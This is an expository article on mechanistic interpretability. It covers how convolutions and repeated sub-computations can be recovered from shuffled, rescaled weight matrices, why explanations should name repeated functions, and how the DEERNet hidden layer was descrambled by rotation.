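# Recovering convolutions and repeated sub-computations from the weights of a neural network

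## A convolution written as a fully connected layer

A convolutional layer in a neural network applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, a sound recording or some other signal. The program that runs the layer stores those weights once. The layer can also be written as a single large matrix in which the same few numbers recur many times, with nothing to mark which entries are copies of the same weight. Could someone given only this matrix, with its rows and columns in an arbitrary order, work out that it is a convolution?

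The puzzle matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by the computations their weights carry out. Training can make a network repeat the same sub-computation in several places, even though nobody designed it to. A convolution is a good test of whether an explanation method can detect this repetition, because the right answer is known in advance.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If each row of a matrix W holds one neuron's weights and a list b holds the biases, a ReLU layer turns an input x into max(0, Wx + b). Training adjusts the weights and biases until the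 network's outputs fit a set of examples.

In a fully connected layer, every output neuron has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer has only a small set of weights, the filter, which it applies at each position. *Conv Nets* (colah, 2014) compares this to writing a function once in programming and calling it from many places.

### From 64 weights to 3

The chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example that starts with a signal of 8 samples and a fully connected layer of 8 hidden neurons. The layer's weight matrix is 8 by 8, so it has 64 free weights.

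We now require that shifting the signal by one sample shifts the output by one neuron, a property called shift equivariance. When the signal is 1 at sample k and 0 elsewhere, the output is column k of the weight matrix W. When the 1 moves to sample k + 1, the output is column k + 1. By equivariance, column k + 1 must equal column k moved down one place, so W[i+1, k+1] = W[i, k]. Each diagonal of W therefore holds a single repeated value, which makes W a Toeplitz matrix. An 8 by 8 matrix has 15 diagonals, so 15 free weights remain.

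Adding locality means that each neuron has non-zero weights only for nearby inputs. If "nearby" means at most one sample away, only three diagonals are non-zero and the layer has 3 free weights. In the full matrix, which is the unrolled convolution, those 3 weights fill 22 of the 64 cells and the other 42 are zero. The reduction in free weights grows quickly with layer size. A fully connected layer from a one-megapixel grey image to a hidden grid of the same size needs a trillion weights, while a convolution with a 3 by 3 filter needs nine.

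Weight sharing is the use of the same values at several places. Weiler proves in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* that weight sharing and equivariance imply each other, and that the bias and the nonlinearity must also be the same at every position. Locality is a separate design choice that follows from neither, and a layer can have it without them. For example, a locally connected version of the 8-sample layer keeps the three diagonals but lets all 22 entries differ.

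A locally connected layer may still learn the same filters at every position, even though its weights are not tied together. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, trained convolutional and locally connected networks to imitate a convolutional teacher. When the input positions were statistically independent, the locally connected network followed the same learning path as the convolutional one but needed P times as many training steps, where P is the number of positions. This result is exact only in the limit of very many features per position and for matched starting points.

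In two dimensions the diagonals are harder to see. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 3 by 3 filter, which fits into a 4 by 4 image at four positions. The matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and each of the nine filter values appears in it four times. Flattening the image into a list splits the filter in each row into three runs with gaps between them. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) describes the general pattern as a doubly block Toeplitz matrix, in which blocks repeat along the diagonals of the matrix and values repeat along the diagonals of each block.

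### Shuffling the neurons

All of this assumes that the neurons stand in spatial order. In a fully connected network they have no reason to. Take a smaller layer with 4 inputs, 4 hidden neurons and the filter (1, 2, 3):

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Here is the same layer with its rows and columns in another order:

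| | x2 | x4 | x1 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| h1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The diagonals are gone, and without the labels few readers would guess they had been there. Yet the network computes the same function, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Suppose the next layer has one neuron with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 for h1 to h4. The input (1, 0, 2, 0) gives the hidden values 2, 7, 4 and 2, and the output is 36. In the shuffled network the input becomes (0, 0, 1, 2), the hidden values are 4, 2, 2 and 7, the next layer's weights are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the output is again 36. The reordering works with ReLU because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

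The order of the columns is unknown only when the inputs are hidden neurons or someone has scrambled the data. In the first layer of an image classifier, the analyst usually knows which pixel each column corresponds to, and can draw each row as a picture of the neuron's receptive field. In deeper layers, the order of both the rows and the columns is unknown.

Training also doesn't push a fully connected network towards a tidy order. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), a fully connected network learned handwritten digits almost equally well with or without a fixed shuffle of the pixels. A convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on the normal images and did consistently worse on the shuffled ones.

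A convolution's structure survives when the rows and columns of its weight matrix are shuffled. Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017), in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, describe a layer by its pattern of equal weights and ask which rearrangements of the rows, paired with rearrangements of the columns, leave that pattern unchanged. Those pairs are exactly the layer's equivariances, provided that different shared weights have different values. For a convolution on a ring, where the last sample is next to the first, moving every row down by one and every column right by one gives back the same matrix. If the matrix is shuffled, some other pair of rearrangements leaves it unchanged. A convolution can therefore be defined without reference to order, and the practical difficulty is finding the pair.

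### What else hides the structure

In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's function. For example, neuron h2 above, with incoming weights 1, 2, 3 and outgoing weight 2, could instead have 10, 20, 30 and 0.2. An analyst searching for equal numbers would then miss it. Scaling each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length helps, but rescaling neurons in the previous layer also multiplies the columns of this layer's weight matrix, so the analyst has to start at the first layer and work upwards.

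Shuffling and rescaling neurons are not always the only weight changes that preserve a network's function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to these two changes. It also constructs networks from which no neuron can be removed, but whose weights can still vary in other ways without affecting the output. The ambiguity is much greater without a nonlinearity. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) notes that any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between two purely linear layers, which mixes the neurons and can destroy both locality and repetition.

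Edges prevent exact repetition even in a network built as a convolution. Rows h1 and h4 above are each missing a weight because the filter extends past the end of the signal. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows that the same happens in images, where the usual handling of borders means some filter values are never applied to some border pixels. Scaling the rows to a standard length slightly increases the mismatch, since the shared middle weight of 2 becomes 0.53 in the complete row h2 and 0.89 in the cut-off row h4. The zeros that programs add around an image also indicate where the border is, as *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) observes, so neurons near the edge can come to behave differently from the rest.

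Copies may also be missing. If two of eight positions hardly mattered for the training examples, a trained network might detect a pattern only at the other six, and then no ordering of the neurons yields complete diagonals.

Noise also makes the convolution harder to recover. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a convolutional network on small colour photographs, rewrote it as a fully connected one, and continued training with every weight free. The weights outside the original windows stayed small, at most 8% of the total by their measure, against about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. The filters also changed little, but entries that had been equal were now only close, and zeros were now only near zero. When a band of non-zero entries is clean, a program can find an ordering that reveals it in time proportional to the size of the input, but *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*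 (2026) warns that a single corrupted entry can destroy the property that the program checks. Its experiments used 60 by 60 matrices with hidden bands 12 entries wide and randomly flipped entries. The best of three approximate methods recovered the row order with a rank correlation of 0.92 at the lightest noise and 0.50 at the heaviest (1 would be perfect).

The most fundamental difficulty is that a function may not have its own neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that the working parts of a network do not generally match single neurons or layers. They study small networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. If several filters share neurons in this way, the rows of the matrix are mixtures of filters, and putting the rows in the right order does not separate the filters.

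### The problem stated exactly

Zhou, Knowles and Finn (2020), in *Meta-Learning Symmetries by Reparameterization*, supply a compact notation. Read the matrix W row by row as one long list, vec(W), and write

vec(W) = Uv

where v holds the filter values and U holds the rule that repeats them. In the 8-sample example v has 3 entries and U is a table of 64 rows and 3 columns. A row of U has a single 1 where the matrix holds a filter value, and only zeros where the matrix holds a zero.

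The problem is to recover the position of each neuron, the filter v and the rule U from a noisy W whose rows and columns have been shuffled and whose neurons have been rescaled, possibly with the help of data. The equation alone does not determine the answer, because any matrix satisfies it if v is the whole list of 64 weights and U copies each one into its place. A further criterion is needed to select the answer with 3 values and a simple rule. The usual candidate is description length, the number of bits or free values needed to state the answer in full.

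Statisticians call a related problem seriation. *Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables* (2025) describes a version in which one has to find the shuffle from a shuffled Toeplitz matrix with random noise added. This version is easier than the neural network problem in two respects. The same shuffle applies to rows and columns, and the values never increase with distance from the diagonal, whereas the values in a trained filter can rise, fall and change sign.

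A shuffled matrix doesn't determine which end of the signal is the left, because reversing both the rows and the columns of the small matrix still gives a convolution, with the filter (3, 2, 1) instead of (1, 2, 3). On a ring the starting point is also arbitrary, so *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering* (2018) scores circular orders only up to a shift.

Data can help recover the pixels' positions, because neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to resemble each other. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) started from handwritten digits with their pixels in random order and recovered the layout without using any network weights, with correlations of 0.995 and 0.947 at two image sizes. The recovered layout does not show what a particular network computes from the pixels.

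### Four questions, and the difference between a copy and reuse

"Finding the structure" covers several achievements, and a method can manage one without the others.

- In what order do the neurons belong? A fully connected network in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) had learned receptive fields that tile its input, but the plot shows the tiling only because the hidden neurons stand sorted by the centres of their fields.
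- Which parts are independent? A module is a part of a network that does one job and depends little on the rest. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) requires that the parts rely on sufficiently different weights or activations (the values that neurons take). Otherwise one could "decompose" a network by duplicating the whole of it several times.
- Do two parts compute the same function? If each part has several neurons, their internal order and scale may differ, and the analyst has to match them up before comparing weights.
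- Where does the network apply the function? An answer lists the places and says which input plays which role at each of them.

A locally connected layer with eight unrelated filters has a spatial order but no repeated function. In the shuffled 4 by 4 matrix, by contrast, two rows contain the values 1, 2 and 3, which suggests a common function even before the order of the rows and columns is known.

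The last two questions also depend on how the network repeats a computation. Copies are separate sets of weights that compute the same function on different inputs, up to relabelling of neurons. Reuse means that one set of weights is applied several times. A convolutional layer reuses weights as a programmer writes it, but its unrolled matrix contains copies. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly unrolls recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, into a chain of layers with equal parameters. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) note in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that a plain feedforward network cannot reuse weights when it must perform one operation on two separate inputs at the same moment, so it can at best contain copies.

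Ablation, which means removing or weakening a part to see whether the output changes, distinguishes the two cases. Deleting one row of the unrolled matrix removes the output at one position and leaves the other seven unchanged, while setting one value of the stored filter to zero can change the output at every position. The two cases also require different searches. An analyst can find copies by comparing weights with each other. Reused weights are stored only once, so the analyst has to run the network and observe that the same weights perform the same computation on different inputs.

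## Why an explanation should separate independent parts and name repeated functions

A list of every weight describes a neural network completely, but nobody would learn much from reading it. A neuron-by-neuron account is little better. Braun and colleagues accept that it is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long, that its neurons often serve several unrelated functions, and that it "fails to carve the network at its joints".

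The phrase goes back to Plato. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates recommends dividing things "where the natural joints are", rather than breaking the parts as a bad carver does (265e). He is sorting kinds of madness, and he compares them to a body that divides into right and left, "with parts called by the same names". The left and right hands are separate parts, but both are called hands. Socrates values grouping things in this way as much as dividing them. The philosopher Kenneth Sayre identifies this grouping with collection, a few lines earlier at 265d, which gathers scattered things "into a single Idea".

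An explanation of a neural network can follow this advice by separating the parts that work independently and giving one name to a function that the network computes in several places.

### The same layer in 451,584 numbers or in 25

A 5 by 5 filter fits entirely inside a 28 by 28 grey image at 24 positions across and 24 down, so a layer that applies it at every position has 576 output neurons. A fully connected layer of this size has 576 × 784 = 451,584 weights. Because of locality, each neuron in the filter layer depends on only 25 pixels, and listing only those weights shortens the list by a factor of about 31, to 14,400. Because of weight sharing, all the neurons use the same filter, and listing it once shortens the list by a further factor of 576, to 25 weights and a rule for where they go.

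The figure of 25 flatters the convolution a little when someone has shuffled the neurons, because "slide the filter across the image" means nothing until each neuron has a position. Picking one order out of all the possible orders of 784 inputs and 576 outputs takes about 10,900 bits. With 32 bits for each weight, the totals are:

| Description | Weights to state | Bits, including positions where needed |
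|---|---|---|
| Every weight separately | 451,584 | 14.5 million |
| Local windows with separate weights | 14,400 | 472,000 |
| One filter and a rule | 25 | 12,000 |

Most of the last description now consists of positions, and it is still 40 times shorter than the one above it.

Braun and colleagues appeal here to the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated the underlying idea in 1962 with an 8 by 8 array of letters in which a few 2 by 2 blocks recur. He described the array in 35 symbols instead of 64 by defining each block once and then stating where the blocks go. Simon added that a structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description. Some trained networks, or parts of them, may likewise have no repetition to name.

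### One function to understand, 576 places to check

A shorter explanation saves the analyst work. Suppose the filter detects vertical edges. An analyst who knows that the layer repeats one filter has to work this out once, whereas an analyst with 576 separate neurons has to work it out 576 times or guess. The analyst still needs to check that the filter repeats, but a program can do this by comparing 576 rows of numbers, which takes much less effort than working out what the numbers do.

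Naming the function also commits the analyst to predictions. Someone who studies ten neurons and claims that the whole layer applies one filter is predicting the output of the other 566 on every possible image, and a single neuron that behaved differently would refute the claim. Ten separate descriptions imply nothing about an eleventh neuron. The prediction can fail, since a trained network may have missing copies or odd behaviour at the borders. If a tenth of the positions didn't match the filter, checking 30 random positions would miss all of the mismatches about 4% of the time.

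*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) measures this advantage as co-explanation, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability an explanation gives to all the observations together and the product of the probabilities it gives to each one alone. Suppose that, before anyone checks its sign, the filter's centre weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each neuron's centre weight then has probability 1/2 of being positive, whether or not the neurons share a filter. If all 576 neurons share one, the probability that all the signs are positive is also 1/2. If the neurons are unrelated, it is (1/2)^576. The shared filter therefore has 575 bits of co-explanation, and the unrelated neurons have none.

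Ayonrinde and Jaburi define unification as the average of the same quantity over the data one might observe. They examine four families of interpretability methods and conclude that current methods often neglect both. They think most highly of compact proofs, which measure understanding by how short a proof about the network's performance can be.

In his 1989 theory of explanation, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that science gives understanding by using "the same patterns of derivation again and again" to reach many conclusions. In classical genetics, one of his examples, a single argument with blanks for the genes, traits and family members predicts how traits are inherited in any number of families. A convolutional filter resembles such an argument, with a blank for the position where it is applied.

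Two of Kitcher's conditions carry over to networks. The first is that a pattern can't be used selectively. If someone explains the path of Mars by a pattern and accepts that the same pattern yields the path of Venus, they must also count the second derivation as an explanation. Likewise, an analyst who names a repeated function should list every place where it applies. The second is that a pattern must be strict enough that its instances are alike. "Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs" fits all 576 neurons in this layer, but it also fits every neuron outside it, so it doesn't help anyone understand the layer.

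### Explanations that add up

Simon's 1962 paper also describes systems he called nearly decomposable, in which components interact strongly within each part and weakly between parts. His example is a building with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room even out in hours, while differences between rooms take days to disappear. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. In a network with this structure, an analyst could study one part and ignore most of the detail in the others.

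Independence also matters for combining explanations of different inputs. Researchers often explain a network one input at a time, by asking which parts it used to complete a particular sentence or recognise a particular photograph. They would like to combine a thousand such explanations into one that covers all thousand inputs, and eventually to explain the whole network. They can do this only if the parts in one explanation don't invalidate the other explanations.

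In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe how a decomposition can reproduce a network's outputs without explaining how the network works. Their own method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and marks which components matter on each input. Someone could meet these requirements by inventing a separate component for every training example. Each would be a set of weights that gives the right output on its own example, and would count as important only there. A last component, never marked as important, would make up the difference between the sum of the others and the network's weights. This decomposition would reproduce every training output using one component at a time, but it would be worthless as an explanation because it could be invented without looking inside the network. Bushnaq and colleagues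 call it a giant lookup table, which will not generalise to new data.

A network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, shows the flaw. Suppose its training inputs are 1 and 3. The invented components are 2 for the first input, 2 for the second, and −2 as the remainder, and they add up to 2 as required. Each input gives the correct output, 2 or 6, when only its own component is on. But if the first two components are both on, the weight becomes 4 and the outputs are 4 and 12, which are wrong.

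Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of the unimportant components is fully or partly removed. Removing all of them at once is too weak a test. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of components that matter on inputs x₁ and x₂, this requirement implies that a network made from the union of S₁ and S₂ gives approximately the right output on both inputs, so the two explanations can be combined.

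The invented decomposition also hides repetition. The network in the example doubles both inputs, but the decomposition represents this single operation as two unrelated components. Kitcher had noticed the same degenerate case in his own theory, a "pattern" so strict that only one argument fits it. Braun and colleagues had earlier described a variant with one invented network for each task instead of each training example, so using fewer, larger pieces does not by itself avoid the problem.

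An opponent who may remove any combination of parts can sometimes exploit random interference from circuitry that plays almost no role, and so make a decomposition that most people would accept fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be. They suggest asking which removals someone would realistically perform, and on which data. This is sensible for editing a model, but it makes independence a matter of degree, with the acceptable degree depending on the purpose.

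### Shortest in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language and on what the reader already knows. A convolution takes one line to describe to someone who knows the word "convolution", but anyone else needs a definition first. An analyst might therefore be able to make any favourite structure look simple by choosing the right vocabulary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities in it, its length in bits given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that different measures can rank explanations differently. A lookup table of the whole training set could count as a single entity under the first measure. A filter whose 25 values follow a bell curve is 25 numbers under the second measure but a short formula under the third.

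The choice of language matters less when a network contains a lot of repetition. Any program in one general-purpose language will run in another with a translator added in front, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. Defining "apply this filter at each position" takes a few lines in almost any language, and for the 28 by 28 image it saves 14,375 weights. For two copies of a nine-value filter it saves only nine weights, so whether the definition shortens the description could well depend on the language. Claims about a few small copies need other evidence, such as an experiment on the network.

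Bushnaq and colleagues' method shortens the description of the weights a network uses on an input. They regard this as a stand-in for their real aim, a short description of the computation, and say that the field has no principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

### Right outputs, wrong mechanism

Some 5 by 5 filters are the product of a column of five numbers and a row of five numbers. Applying the column to the image and then the row to the result gives exactly the same output as applying the whole filter, and this description needs 10 numbers instead of 25. It is a fine way to write down the filter, but it is false as an account of what the network does, because it includes an intermediate image of 672 values that the network never computes.

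*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a companion paper to *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation to produce the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness requires its steps to match the network's internal steps, and corresponds to what Bushnaq and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness.

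The gap is a practical problem for methods that train a readable replacement for part of a network. One such replacement is a transcoder, a wide layer with few active units that is trained to imitate one of the network's own layers. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports interpretability researcher Chris Olah's warning that a transcoder may predict the right outputs through shortcuts or memorised cases. One proposed remedy is to also train it to match the layer's derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. This rules out some replacements that get the right outputs in the wrong way, but it would not rule out the column-and-row account, which has the right derivatives everywhere.

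Many researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that does a given job. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit can agree with the full model only on the tested input and otherwise compute a vastly different function. The paper treats agreement over a whole range of inputs as necessary for matching the model's algorithm, but still only a crude substitute for matching it.

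So we should check a short description against more than the network's outputs. For the unrolled convolution, we can do this directly by rebuilding all 451,584 weights from the filter and the rule and comparing them with the originals. Braun and colleagues apply a similar check in their experiments on toy models. They train the components to add up to the original weights, and in some cases they also match some of the hidden activations. As the lookup table showed, adding up to the right weights is not enough, and we also need tests that remove components. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise argues that an explanation taken from a replacement model primarily explains the replacement, and that a diagram of how information flows through it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention.

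### Copies that are not quite copies

Someone eager to find repeated functions in a network may see repetition that isn't there. In *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, Roland describes a similar worry, that someone who seeks unification too eagerly will impose artificial structure on the world, and argues that Kitcher's answer to it is unsatisfactory.

Suppose that 570 of the 576 neurons share a filter, while six neurons over one corner of the image each have one weight with a different value. An analyst can describe this layer accurately by giving the common filter and the six exceptions, which takes 31 values plus the locations of the exceptions. A full list of the 14,400 weights would also be accurate, but the exceptions would be much harder to find in it. "One filter, applied everywhere" would be shorter, but wrong about the corner, where the layer does something unusual.

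Small differences everywhere are more common in trained networks, and the same approach works for them. Suppose an analyst records each weight with 12 bits, and the differences between the copies and the common filter fall within a range 1/256 as wide as that of the weights. Each difference needs only 4 bits. Storing the filter and all the differences takes 57,900 bits, compared with 172,800 for storing the weights separately, and loses no information.

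An analyst can test whether the differences between copies matter by replacing every copy with the common filter and checking whether the network's outputs change. This is a better test than measuring the size of the differences, because a large difference in a weight that always reads a black pixel has no effect, while a tiny one can change a close decision. The replacement could still change the output on a rare input that wasn't tested.

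### More than one way to carve

There may be no unique way to divide a network into parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 circuits gave perfect answers. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

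They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, so that changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Researchers also reach conflicting explanations without an exhaustive search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model.

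This is the most serious objection, but the circuit counts come from a lenient test. A circuit passed if it worked with the rest of the network deleted. The test did not check whether the circuit would still work with some of the deleted parts restored, which is the condition that ruled out the lookup table. Méloux and colleagues point to stricter criteria, which require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would be enough, and ask whether a completely different candidate should be dismissed because it has one more node.

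In their experiments, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, with a clear decline up to four gates. They had expected this because they thought a network with more to compute would use its neurons more efficiently. Repetition might reduce the number of explanations further. If two explanations fit one part of a network equally well, but only one of them also fits 50 other places, an analyst has a reason to prefer that one. Nobody has shown that these conditions together leave exactly one explanation.

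Some of the remaining differences between explanations are harmless. For example, a layer with ten filters and 576 positions has 5,760 neurons, and we can sort them into ten groups by filter or 576 groups by position. Grouping by filter is useful for studying what the layer detects, while grouping by position is useful for studying which region of the image affected the output. Both groupings are correct, and we can convert either one into the other. Méloux and colleagues do not count such cases as incompatible. They count explanations as incompatible only if they serve the same goal and simplify in the same way, but differ on the algorithm or its location.

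The essay *Plato's joints* considers skeletons from the points of view of the butcher and the biologist, and concludes that there is no single natural way to divide an animal's body into skeletal parts. Kitcher allows that the best way to weigh few patterns against many conclusions may sometimes be indeterminate. Méloux and colleagues cite a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

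One pragmatic response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, which is reasonable for many engineering purposes. This standard may not be enough when the explanation has to hold on untested inputs, because explanations that agree on every test so far can disagree on those inputs.

Simon raised a further doubt about his own thesis. Complex systems may seem to consist of nearly independent parts because the ones that don't are too hard for people to understand or even notice. In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues leave open the similar question of whether true mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toy models. An unrolled convolution avoids this difficulty because its designer put the repetition there and knows what a correct answer looks like.

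## Reordering the neurons of a trained network until its structure shows

When a fully connected network has learned its weights from data, there is no known correct structure to compare against, but the physics of its task can suggest what to look for. DEERNet is a small network for measuring distances inside large molecules. In *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) rearranged DEERNet's hidden layer until a specialist could interpret the weights.

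In double electron–electron resonance (DEER), an experimenter attaches two magnetic tags to a molecule and records a signal that oscillates at a frequency proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between the tags. A sample contains many molecules with different distances, so the recording is the sum of their oscillations, plus noise and a slowly changing baseline. Recovering the distribution of distances from the recording is hard because very different distributions can produce nearly the same recording. Conventional solvers rely on regularisation, which adds an assumption, such as that the distribution is smooth. DEERNet matched the best of these solvers, but nobody knew how it worked.

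The simplest version of DEERNet multiplies 256 time samples by a matrix W₁ to get 80 hidden values, applies an S-shaped activation function, multiplies by a second matrix W₂, and applies a final function that keeps the 256 outputs positive. The columns of W₁ are ordered by time and the rows of W₂ by distance, as in the data. The 80 hidden neurons are in no particular order, because their starting weights are random and training doesn't favor any order, since shuffling the neurons leaves the training error unchanged.

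### A search over rotations

Amey and colleagues insert a matrix P and its inverse between W₁ and the first activation function:

y = F₂ W₂ F₁ P⁻¹ P W₁ x

The two cancel, so the output stays the same, and the analyst can read PW₁ in place of W₁. If P is a permutation, PW₁ is W₁ with its rows reordered. But 80 neurons have about 7 × 10¹¹⁸ orders, and an optimiser can't move gradually from one to the next. The method therefore searches the rotations of 80-dimensional space, a group called SO(80), because an optimiser can adjust a rotation gradually.

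In the larger search, each row of PW₁ usually mixes the weights of all 80 neurons, while the activation function still acts on the original neurons. PW₁ can therefore show which signals the layer as a whole passes on, but not what any single neuron computes.

The next step is to score how readable a given P makes the layer. DEERNet's input is a signal in time, so the method looks for hidden signals that are smooth too. It measures the roughness of a list v by ‖Dv‖², where D takes the second derivative, so that sharp bends count heavily. For the whole training set, the quantity to minimise is

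η(P) = ‖D P S‖², with S = W₁X

where each column of X is one recording and the double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The formula scores the signals that leave the layer and places no direct demand on the weights.

We can measure the roughness of four hidden values on a ring by adding each value's two neighbours, subtracting twice the value itself, and summing the squares of the results. The list (0, 1, 2, 1) has a roughness of 8, and the same values in the order (0, 2, 1, 1) have a roughness of 20. A rotation can turn either list into four equal values of about 1.22, which have a roughness of 0. The method therefore needs many recordings, because some rotation can flatten any single signal, but no rotation can flatten thousands of different ones at once.

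Without a constraint, the optimiser would choose P = 0. To keep P a rotation, the method writes it as P = (I − Q)(I + Q)⁻¹, a formula known as the Cayley transform. Here Q is antisymmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. For 80 neurons Q has 3,160 free values. An earlier version of the paper, Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019), derives the gradient:

∂η/∂Q = −2 (I + Q)⁻ᵀ (DᵀD) P (SSᵀ) (I + P)ᵀ

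The method uses the 100,000 recordings only to compute SSᵀ, an 80 by 80 matrix, and needs to do so only once. L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, then adjusts Q.

### Filters, frequencies and polynomials

The raw W₁ looks like noise, while PW₁ shows interlocking waves. Amey and colleagues took the Fourier transform of PW₁ along both dimensions, which gives a table of how much each input frequency contributes to each output frequency. High input frequencies contribute almost nothing, so the layer acts as a low-pass filter and removes noise. Frequency zero contributes nothing, so the layer also acts as a notch filter and removes the baseline. Within the band of frequencies that remains, the large entries follow a cubic curve, as if the layer replaced each frequency by its cube root. This suits the task, because the cube root of 1/r³ is 1/r.

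A convolution on a ring can strengthen or weaken each frequency but can't turn it into another, so its table is zero off the diagonal. The two filters are convolutions, but the rescaling is not, so W₁ as a whole is not an unrolled convolution.

For the second layer, Amey and colleagues rotated the hidden side of W₂ to make both the hidden signals and that side of the matrix smooth. The rotated matrix maps fast oscillations to short distances and slow ones to long distances. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into paired input and output patterns, each pair with its own strength. The input patterns were slightly distorted sine waves. The output patterns resembled Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in which each member has one more wiggle than the last. W₂ uses fewer of them than a 256-point grid could hold, so it can't produce very jagged distributions.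 On this reading, that is how DEERNet regularises the problem, though the researchers don't know why it uses Chebyshev polynomials in particular.

They also say that SVD is informative only after descrambling. That is true of the sine waves, which lie on the hidden side of W₂. But rotating the hidden side doesn't change the output patterns, so the polynomials must already be visible in the SVD of the original matrix.

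To check their account, Amey and colleagues built a replica of DEERNet from a conventional notch filter, a conventional low-pass filter and one matrix for rescaling and converting to distances. With occasional adjustments to the filters' frequency bands, it performed about as well as the network. This is decent evidence that the task calls for the two filters, but weaker evidence for the rest of their account. They computed the matrix by least squares from recordings and their correct answers, without using the network's weights, so the replica would have worked equally well if DEERNet used neither cube roots nor Chebyshev polynomials.

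Each of 100 independently trained networks yielded the same interpretation, apart from differences in circular shifts, signs and the phases of frequency components. So the structure isn't an accident of one training run, but the agreement doesn't rule out that the method itself produces the pattern every time.

The 2019 version also covers a three-layer DEERNet, whose middle layer inverts the phase of some frequencies and not others. Amey and colleagues suggest that the overall transformation sometimes has to include a mirror reflection, which gradual changes to a rotation cannot produce, and that the middle layer supplies it. If so, the determinant of that layer's weight matrix should be negative, and it was. This is weak evidence, because half of all random matrices have a negative determinant.

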